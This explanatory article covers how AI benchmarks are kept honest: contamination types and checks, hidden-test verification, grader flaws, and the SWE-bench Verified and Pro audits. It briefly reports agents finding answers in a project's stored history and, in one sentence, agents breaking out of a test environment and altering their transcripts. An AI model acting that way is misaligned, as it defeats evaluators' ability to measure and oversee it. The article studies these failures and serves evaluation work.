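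The collection is cheap to renew because contest organizers write the problems anyway, and the maintainers mainly have to gather them and assemble the tests that grade the answers. If a model writes 20,000 tokens for each of 1,000 problems, a run costs only about $1,000 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. Using only the newest problems lowers the cost but makes the results less precise, and more of the collection becomes too old to use with every new model. The evaluator also has to trust the developer's account of when the training data ends, and has to keep the model off the web, where people post solutions soon after a contest.

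LiveCodeBench sacrifices breadth. Contest problems are short, self-contained and gradable by a program, so results on them are weak evidence of whether a model can maintain a large piece of software. Contest organizers also set the difficulty for human contestants. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five models were already within 3.9 points of each other, for an index of 0.77.

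GardenBench, the set of everyday tests that costs about $50 to run, combines private tasks with frequent testing. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues wrote just over 100 tests in 11 groups. The tests include identifying birds and countries from pictures, finding a route on a transit map, decoding ciphers and counting the clothes in a wardrobe. Each model gets one attempt per test, with no tools and a five-minute limit, and a program checks whether the answer exactly matches the expected text. A full run takes up to an hour.

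To save money, the team ran five of the more expensive models less than once a day. Those five include all three models that swapped places at the top, so the evidence for the swap comes from only a few runs of each.

GardenBench leaves out web searches and long tasks, but some of its tests are still hard. The best model averaged 73% overall, and the average across models was below 15% on the wardrobe and bookshelf groups. Strict marking explains some of the low scores. A correct answer fails if the model adds an explanation, and a book title fails if the author is missing.

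The team doesn't publish the full set of tests, but the harness repeatedly sends the same questions to the same companies. After a year, it would be hard to tell whether a slow rise in scores came from better models or from exposure to the questions. This matters less for detecting sudden changes in a model from one day to the next, which is the team's main aim.

### Letting outsiders verify a hidden test

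The simplest proposal is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the tasks before testing. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. As *IMMACULATE* (2026) explains, publishing the hash commits the evaluator to the file's contents without revealing them. The evaluator adds random text to the file before computing the hash, so that nobody can confirm a guess about a short answer by hashing it. After retiring the tasks, the evaluator publishes the file and the random text, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the original.

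Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks before testing, then revealing the tasks afterwards, proves that the evaluator didn't change them after seeing the scores, but not that the answers are right or that nobody showed the tasks to a developer. An evaluator could also publish fingerprints for twenty sets of tasks and later reveal only the set that favored a particular model, so readers need a public record of every set.

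Wohnig and colleagues built fingerprints into PeerBench, a prototype platform where many people contribute tests. While a test is in use, at least three reviewers rate it based on small random portions, shown as images that are hard to copy. Tests with better ratings count for more in a model's score. When a test is retired, the platform publishes it with the models' answers and the reviews. Reviewers earn their reputation by agreeing with the consensus, which discourages careless ratings but also penalizes a reviewer who spots an error that everyone else missed.

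Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, use the same technique for grading. A model acting as grader has to commit to its score before it learns which model wrote the answer. They demonstrated this on a test blockchain, after a pilot with 58 questions. The technique could make blind grading easier to verify, but it doesn't keep the tasks secret.

Trusted hardware lets an evaluator test a developer's model without sending the developer the questions. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed running private benchmarks in a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. Trask and colleagues have now done this with a commercial model. One party rents a machine whose chips encrypt everything in the sealed area's memory. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the software running there, and both parties check it against the published source code. The developer uploads the model, the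 evaluator uploads the tasks, and the code runs only if both approve. The evaluator gets the overall scores, and then the sealed area shuts down. Trask and colleagues report that this adds less than 5% to the computing required.

An early pilot in 2024, with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, used the outdated GPT-2 and five sample rows of data, so neither side had a secret worth protecting. Both sides did in the 2026 trial, where Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the industry group MLCommons supplied private prompts from its safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private test set.

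Readers still have to trust that the chip manufacturers and the cloud company won't work together to break the seal. In this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud and employs many of the researchers, so the evaluators were relying mainly on the chip manufacturers. A repeat on another company's cloud, with one of the strongest current models, would be more convincing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a useful addition, a published fingerprint of the model, which would let customers check that they are using the tested version. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret data, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but according to *IMMACULATE* they cost substantially more.

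Using several independent evaluators requires no special technology. If three groups write separate private tests of the same ability, a model that has been exposed to one of them should score noticeably higher on that test than on the others. Wohnig and colleagues rely partly on such comparisons to catch contributors who favor a particular model, but their system is only a prototype and has no record yet of catching anyone. Scores may also differ because tests with the same label can measure different skills. Writing three sets of tasks costs about three times as much as writing one.

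## Checking whether the model has had access to the answers

A hidden test set stops developers from training on its tasks, but the answers can still reach a model in other ways. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, which they call direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired. They arrange the types according to which precautions fail against each.

| What gives the answer away | Example | What works against it | What fails |
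|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself (direct) | The training data includes a web page with the benchmark's questions and answers | Keeping the tasks private, or removing them from the training data | Searching only for exact copies, if someone has reworded the task |
| Its source material (derivative) | Experts write private genetics questions from published case reports, and the reports are in the training data | Tracing where each task's facts come from; tasks that combine several sources | Keeping the tasks private |
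| A later-known outcome (temporal) | A task asks for the gene behind a disease, given only old evidence, but training ended after the discovery | Asking about things still unknown when training ended | Tracing the sources, which are older than the discovery |
| The general pattern (distributional) | New word problems follow a template so common that the model can skip the reasoning | Changing names and numbers or adding irrelevant details, then comparing scores | Writing new tasks after training ended |
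| Answers found during the test (acquired) | A coding agent finds the finished repair in the project's stored history | Cutting off the web, cleaning the test environment, reading transcripts | Every precaution about training data |

Angulo and colleagues say that holding out a test set blocks only the first of these routes, because it controls only where the tasks go. In the genetics example, nobody outside the team has seen the questions, but the case reports link each patient's symptoms to a gene, so a model can answer from that link without weighing any evidence. This counts as contamination if the score is supposed to show reasoning, but not if it is supposed to show medical knowledge.

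Keeping a benchmark secret helps slightly more than they claim. An agent with web access can't look up the answers to an unpublished benchmark, so a held-out set also blocks one form of the fifth type. It doesn't help if the agent finds the source documents, or finds files left behind in the test environment.

Knowledge of the general pattern is the hardest type to tell apart from real ability. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models the same 80 programming problems in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python, but none solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages. The models may have learned Python's patterns more than programming in general. But the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose (one has only eight commands, and another looks like the script of a play), and a good human programmer would do much worse in them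 too.

### What each check needs

Outside evaluators can test on their own for the general pattern and for answers found during a test. Testing for the other three types often requires the training data or a reliable date for the end of training, which only the developer has.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | Main cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Computing time to search it | Misses reworded tasks; flags common phrases |
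| Asking for recall | Access to the model, and for the best version its weights | A few dollars, up to an extra run | Mistakes good guesses for memory; misses what the model doesn't write out |
| Altered or new tasks | Access to the model | Writing and checking tasks | The new tasks may be harder or easier; leaked knowledge can help on altered tasks too |
| Date splits | Dates for the tasks and for the end of training | Almost nothing | Difficulty changes over time; the developer's date may be wrong |
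| Public against private halves | A private half of equal difficulty | Writing and guarding the private tasks | Small halves give noisy results |
| Reading transcripts | Full records of the agent's work | Reading time, or a second model | Misses answers that the model knew all along and never mentioned |

### Searching the training data

The usual overlap check looks for long runs of identical words, and newer versions also look for passages with a similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses both methods to compare 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks. The comparison excludes the benchmarks' answers, so it would miss a training task that contained only an answer. It also can't rule out copies in the far larger body of text a language model first learns from.

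Finding overlap doesn't show how much it affects scores. *IronLLM* (2026), which introduces small models for devices such as robots, compares scores with and without the flagged tasks. On most benchmarks the difference was within 2.5 points, and on several the score rose slightly without them. That suggests little inflation, but the developers were checking their own models, and any reworded tasks that the search missed are still in the cleaned test sets.

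Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, instead searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met this criterion. A page on the web may never have entered a given model's training data, and the search may have missed pages that did, so the share of questions the model saw in training could be higher or lower.

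The same study estimates that contamination added about 4 points to MMLU scores. It calculated this figure, rather than measuring the effect, by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4.

### Asking the model to recall the tasks

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested six models' memory of the questions. They hid a wrong option and asked the models for its original wording, and they blanked out a word in the question and asked for the missing word. This method flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, more than five times as many as the web search.

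Many of those flags are probably false alarms. Language models learn by predicting text, and a good one can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The study uses picking a word at random as its baseline, which is far too low.

A better comparison is with questions that no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies the hidden-option test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models guessed far fewer options on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks, but they still guessed some, so an evaluator should report the difference between old and new questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly recommends that every audit include an analysis of false alarms. Such an analysis is affordable, since 1,000 short probes of 300 input and 50 output tokens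 cost about $5.50 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, if the model answers without reasoning first.

Evidence of a leak is much harder to explain away when a model writes out entire test questions that weren't in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for this in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers give the model five solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it has answered. They count a leak only if the new text matches another complete test question, including its options and answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and reproduced a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9%.

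Even this strict test can give false alarms. The WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of almost identical sentences, so a model can produce one sentence from the other, and the test flagged 13% to 14% of the benchmark as leaked for all four models. A low result doesn't prove that a model is clean, because it may have been trained on answers that it doesn't write out. The method works best on models that anyone can download, since it needs a model that will continue a text freely.

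### Comparing original tasks with new or altered ones

The best-known comparison of this kind is GSM1k, from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The team, at Scale AI, built it to match GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems. They started with 2,108 problems written by people and discarded any for which a second person got a different answer. They then dropped others so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

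The team also checked that the two sets were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models that couldn't have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both.

The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model had only memorized answers. These models are long out of date, but the study's careful matching of the two problem sets is still worth copying.

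Altering existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. A changed requirement can make a task harder, and the comparison includes no model known not to have seen the original tasks, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to contamination.

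Rewording a question to check whether a model has seen it can also change how hard it is. When Reddy M and Karmakar replaced names in MMLU questions with descriptions, scores fell by 7 points on average. Some of that drop may have occurred because descriptions are harder to follow than names. GPT-4o's score didn't fall, but the model had written the new versions, which may have made them easier for it to answer.

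An altered test can also miss contamination entirely. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created tasks whose answers depend on arbitrary facts that a model can't work out, then trained pairs of copies of the same model on opposite halves of the facts. For each task, the difference in score between the copy that had seen the relevant fact and the one that hadn't shows the effect of exposure. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the kind of task. The average gain was 6.3 points on both the original and the reworded tasks, so comparing the two versions would not have revealed the contamination. The average gain was still about 4 points after a deeper change to the structure of the tasks. These tasks are artificial, because a model could only guess without the leaked fact, but they show that a steady score after rewording is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen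 the answers.

The gap between original and altered tasks also has to be bigger than chance would produce. Suppose a model scores 92% on 250 original tasks and 84% on 250 separate altered ones. The standard error of the 8-point gap is:

> √[(0.92 × 0.08) ÷ 250 + (0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 250] ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 8-point gap, so it runs from about 2 to 14 points. The model probably does worse on the altered tasks, but the evaluator can't say whether the difference is trivial or very large. With 100 tasks in each set, the interval runs from about −1 to 17 points. Because that range includes zero, the same gap could be due to chance.

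The evaluator needs to test a model that can't have seen the originals, because the interval doesn't show whether the altered tasks are harder. If that model's score drops by 5 points, contamination can explain only about 3 of the 8 points.

Comparing older and newer tasks, as LiveCodeBench allows, can't detect practice with the general pattern, because a new task may follow an old template.

### An audit that garbles the questions

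Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, rewrote questions by having one copy of a model pass each question to a second copy, which answered without seeing the original. In the clean version, the first copy passed on the question as fully as possible. In the noisy version, one to nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and a final copy answered from their combined output.

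Garbling a question should make it harder, so Song and colleagues argue that if a model does better on garbled questions, the fragments have probably triggered its memory of the benchmark. With one rewriter, 5 of the 12 models scored higher than they had on the original questions, and with eight rewriters, 10 did. With nine rewriters, across all 12 models and 100 questions, 180 wrong answers became right and 116 right answers became wrong, a net gain of about 5 percentage points.

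Contamination is only one possible explanation. Nine copies of a model process the question nine times, and what they pass on may contain hints about the answer. A single model can also beat its clean score by several points on 100 questions by chance. The obvious control is to repeat the audit with newly written questions, because if garbling helps there too, memory can't be the reason. Song and colleagues used only a public benchmark, so their result justifies little more than a closer look at these models.

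### Comparing public and private halves

An evaluator who publishes part of a benchmark and keeps the rest private can check whether models do better on the public part. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) splits 820 reasoning tasks written for Meta into 615 public and 205 private ones. Across 47 configurations of 22 models, the public and private results correlated at about 0.97.

This correlation shows that the two parts measure much the same thing, which makes them a good baseline for later models. All 820 tasks were still private when the team ran the tests, so no model could have trained on either part, and the result can't show whether publishing tasks does harm. The correlation would stay high even if publication raised every model's public score equally, so evaluators should look mainly at the gap between public and private scores.

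Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose gap is more than twice its standard error, which may be too strict. The margins of error published for the whole benchmark imply a threshold of roughly 0.12 units on the GIM ability scale, which runs about 3 units from the weakest model to the strongest. The median gap among these clean configurations was 0.13, so the rule would flag about half of them for review. A threshold based on the clean results would work better. Only one clean configuration in 20 had a gap above about 0.45, although a limit that high would miss mild contamination.

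Each GIM task took about 11 hours of expert work, so at $100 an hour the private part alone would cost about $226,000.

### Reading what the agent did

A transcript lists an agent's commands, searches and web pages, so it can show whether the agent found the answer or worked it out. Reviewers look for signs such as a search for the benchmark's name or a request for later versions of the project's code. A second model can read the transcripts first and flag the suspicious ones, so that people need to read only those. If 100 transcripts average 90,000 tokens each, having GPT-6 Astra read them all costs about $90 at its input price.

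Transcripts sometimes reveal contamination from training as well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a model to search transcripts from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for rules that appear only in the hidden tests. The search flagged Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63 tasks and the earlier Kimi K3 on one.

The researchers also asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for one task, harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach. It gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task never mentions them. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so the model could have guessed them. The paper also describes a more convincing earlier audit, in which the model kept following a hidden rule after researchers edited the task to contradict it.

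In July 2026, agents also deliberately broke out of a test environment. The transcripts were altered in that case, so evaluators need some monitoring that the agent can't reach.

### How much contamination adds to a score

In the worst case, contamination can account for nearly the whole score. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a 10-part version of HELM. The models had fewer than 250 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while leading models have many billions. One model with 69 million parameters was trained on nine of the ten parts and beat the best model on the leaderboard on all nine. On the tenth part, a set of science questions called OpenBookQA, which it had not trained on, it scored 0%, while the best model scored 97.2%.

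This was deliberate cheating, so it shows what is possible, not what is common. A single unseen test would easily catch it. Milder cases are harder to notice because the model also has some real ability. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorize 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, ahead of GPT-4o-mini's 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

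*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates the scores of released models with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The corrected scores aren't estimates of true ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. For example, ERNIE's corrected score of 3.7% on HumanEval is surely far too low. But leaks that the method missed still count in a model's favor.

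The amount of leakage varied widely between benchmarks, even for the same model. ERNIE wrote out 80% of GSM8K but none of MATH-500, and 85% of OpenBookQA but less than 0.1% of ARC-Easy, another set of science questions. A correction worked out on one benchmark therefore can't be applied to another, so evaluators have to measure the inflation in public scores separately for each benchmark and each model.

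### Preparing every model equally

A developer can also raise a model's score without leaking answers, by training it on the type of task the benchmark tests. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has studied this with colleagues. He has written a book on benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

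Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't regard training on the test task as cheating. A developer might add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores, and both may make the model more useful. But both also make comparisons unfair, since one model may beat another only because it was trained more on that kind of task.

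The team compared 56 models, adjusting for the computing used to train each one. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The team then trained every model further on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

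The newer models' lead probably comes more from practice with MMLU's multiple-choice format than from memorized answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, which has no lettered options. When the team turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice, the newer models scored higher than the older ones.

Hardt and colleagues propose giving every model the same extra training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the extra training and 88% afterwards.

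Some evidence suggests that the extra training did not make the models artificially alike. The team also measured how well each model predicted recent text from Wikipedia and other sites. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before the extra training closely matched the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78.

The remedy requires a lot of training. The study took about 4,400 training runs to produce 1,464 models, because it kept the best of three versions of each, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. The team argues that evaluators could offset some of this work by using fewer benchmarks, because a ranking on one would carry over to others. That may be true for multiple-choice questions, which made up most of the study, but nobody has shown it for agents. The method also needs training examples for each benchmark. The team required at least 1,000, and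 many benchmarks no longer come with any.

The most serious objection is that companies with closed models may not let evaluators train them. The team replies that the fault then lies with the company. That may be fair, but it doesn't help someone who has to compare closed models now. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt isn't an adequate substitute for training, because the original tests on MMLU and GSM8K already included five in the prompt and the newer models still had their large lead.

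Comparing models after equal preparation is also useful to a company that is choosing a model to train on its own data. A company that will use the model as sold should look at the ordinary score, preferably on tasks like its own, because any practice the developer has already given the model is part of what the company is buying.

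## Checking whether the test grades answers correctly

A model that has never seen the answers can still get the wrong score if the grader makes mistakes. Graders commonly pass wrong answers, which raises the score, and fail right ones, which lowers it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven.

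| Grader | Cost of marking one answer | How a wrong answer passes | How a right answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Almost nothing | The agent lists every possible answer and one of them matches | The answer is in a form the key doesn't include |
| Program tests | A little computing time | The tests skip the case where the program breaks | The tests demand details that the task never mentions |
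| Model judge | Cents for a short answer, $66 for a PaperBench paper | The judge favors long answers, lists or its own writing | The judge doesn't know enough to recognize a right answer |
| Human expert | Often tens of dollars | The expert misses an error | Experts disagree about what counts as right |

Grading errors can change scores substantially. KernelBench evaluates programs that agents write for graphics processors. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the shape or memory layout of the data, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of programs marked correct by 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke because websites had changed since the benchmark came out. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

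Human experts have drawbacks besides their price. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses experts to mark models' answers to executive decision tasks, points out that a second panel would produce different numbers. The original experts also become unavailable over time, so adding a new model a year later may mean repeating the whole study.

Model judges are appealing because they are much cheaper than human experts. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs 15 minutes per answer, marking 1,000 answers costs $25,000. GPT-6 Astra could mark them for about $45 if it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 per answer. But a judge's marks can change with the wording of its prompt or the order in which it sees the answers. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators either treat the judge's marks as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as asking the judge several times.

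### How much human marking a model judge can replace

A better correction is to have people mark a small random sample of the answers that the judge has marked. The evaluator then calculates:

> corrected score = judge's average on the other answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample

This removes the judge's bias, but the correction comes from a small sample and so is imprecise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human marking such methods can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks, then at best:

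> human marks needed with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × human marks needed without it

They proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the correct marks no more often than the tested model answers correctly. Even with unlimited marks from the judge, the evaluator therefore needs at least half as many human marks as they would without it.

Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The judge passes 810 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, so it marks 850 of the 1,000 correctly. But 90 of the 130 answers it fails are right, so a fail is more likely to be the judge's mistake than the model's, and the judge's marks carry little information. Here ρ² is only about 0.07, and using the judge reduces the number of human marks needed by about 7%.

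A model judge with an 85% agreement rate can still score a model up to 15 points too high or too low, though many evaluators cite such rates to justify using one. The error can also differ between models, so without further evidence the evaluator can be sure of a ranking only when two models' true scores are more than 30 points apart. In the worst case the ranking reverses. If the judge's own answers serve as the key, a better model is marked wrong each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes. When Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, as the key, the order of the top ten models changed considerably.

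The experiments used MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' replies. With right-or-wrong marks, using a model as the judge never cut the number of human marks needed by more than half, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the limit is a mathematical result and holds for newer ones too.

The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. Judging is easier with the correct answer or detailed marking criteria. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the tested model, the possible saving rises from a half to seven-eighths. A model judge is therefore a reasonable choice for weaker models and for answers that are easy to check. For a new model that may be better than the judge, the evaluator should budget for many human marks and estimate ρ from a small double-marked sample before deciding how many.

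### An agent that passed by doing nothing

Program checks can also fail in simple ways. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), an agent acts as a customer service representative, and the harness compares the company's database at the end with the correct final state. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

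An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. A few other tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text, so an agent that also prints the whole database would reach 40%.

This makes published scores hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the source of the shared leaderboard costs above, lists scores on 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 scored 30% in a run that cost $53, and o3 scored 20% in a run that cost $45. Both scored lower than an agent that costs nothing, although they presumably solved some tasks that it couldn't.

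Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50, so Opus may have passed all 19 of those and only 8 of the 31 that required a change, or none of the 19 and 27 of the 31. Its success rate on tasks that required a change could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 87%. Reporting the two groups separately would settle this without new runs, and running a do-nothing agent on any new benchmark costs almost nothing. The problem remains relevant to the successor, τ²-bench. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that many of its tasks also call for a refusal, and that these are the tasks on which scoring the outcome and scoring the agent's behavior give different results.

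### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

Developers have relied on the SWE-bench family more than on most benchmarks, and its history shows how hard it is to grade even code. Each task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model an issue, usually a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second already passes and should still pass afterwards.

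The programmers who originally fixed the issue wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to check 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. Three engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard entry in announcements of new models.

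By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks, so it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every reported fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 of these and too broad in 26, and the other 7 had various problems.

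A task from the project pylint has an overly strict test. The task is to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the tests can't start.

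A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too broad. The original change fixed three separate issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also checked whether models had memorized the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and let GPT-5 question another model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach between turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of one fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's text and fix from only the task's ID number.

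The examples show that models from three developers had been trained on at least some of the material. They don't show how much each model had memorized, because OpenAI published selected cases and no rates. GPT-5 was also given the answers and could have revealed them, although OpenAI used another model to check for this.

Unfair tests favor models that remember the project, which makes the effect of memory on scores worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model with no memory of the project would probably have failed, even if it was better at programming.

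OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. A model could still score higher by passing faulty tasks through luck or memory.

### Five months with SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI had built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, with longer descriptions that list requirements. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would also switch to the benchmark for its public dashboard, because developers were moving away from SWE-bench Verified. On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

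In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at all the tasks, and it flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

1. AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a point that the description leaves open. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
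2. Five engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view of the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the filter's analysis. This review counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarized the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete fixes passed. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others misled models. In one case, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

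These counts imply that part of the top score came from broken tasks. The agents counted 72.6% of the tasks as sound, and the engineers counted 65.9%. A model that solved only sound tasks could score no higher than those percentages.

> 80.3 − 72.6 = 7.7 points
>
> 80.3 − 65.9 = 14.4 points

The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least 56 to 105 tasks that the reviewers judged broken, which account for 8 to 14 points of its score. If the model solved only 90% of the sound tasks, the figure rises to between 15 and 21 points. Some of those passes may have been deserved, because a good programmer can happen to choose the name that a strict test requires. Others may have come from weak tests or from memory, and these cases can't be distinguished from the score alone.

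### Whether the audits are right

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. The audit therefore doesn't support applying the percentage to all 500 tasks, which would give 297 faulty ones. The 16.4% figure is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Those are unlikely to have many overly strict tests, because o3 kept passing them, but they could easily have weak ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a project to write stronger tests for Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 leaderboard entries, and all 30 entries changed rank.

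OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models it compares with its own. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the second audit to 8 July, the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models stood to benefit from Pro's decline. Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, in its coding index in June, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro. After the change, the agent's index score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

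On the other hand, both audits embarrassed OpenAI, which had created Verified and had recommended Pro only five months earlier. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the audits properly. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its label for each task, and wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail.

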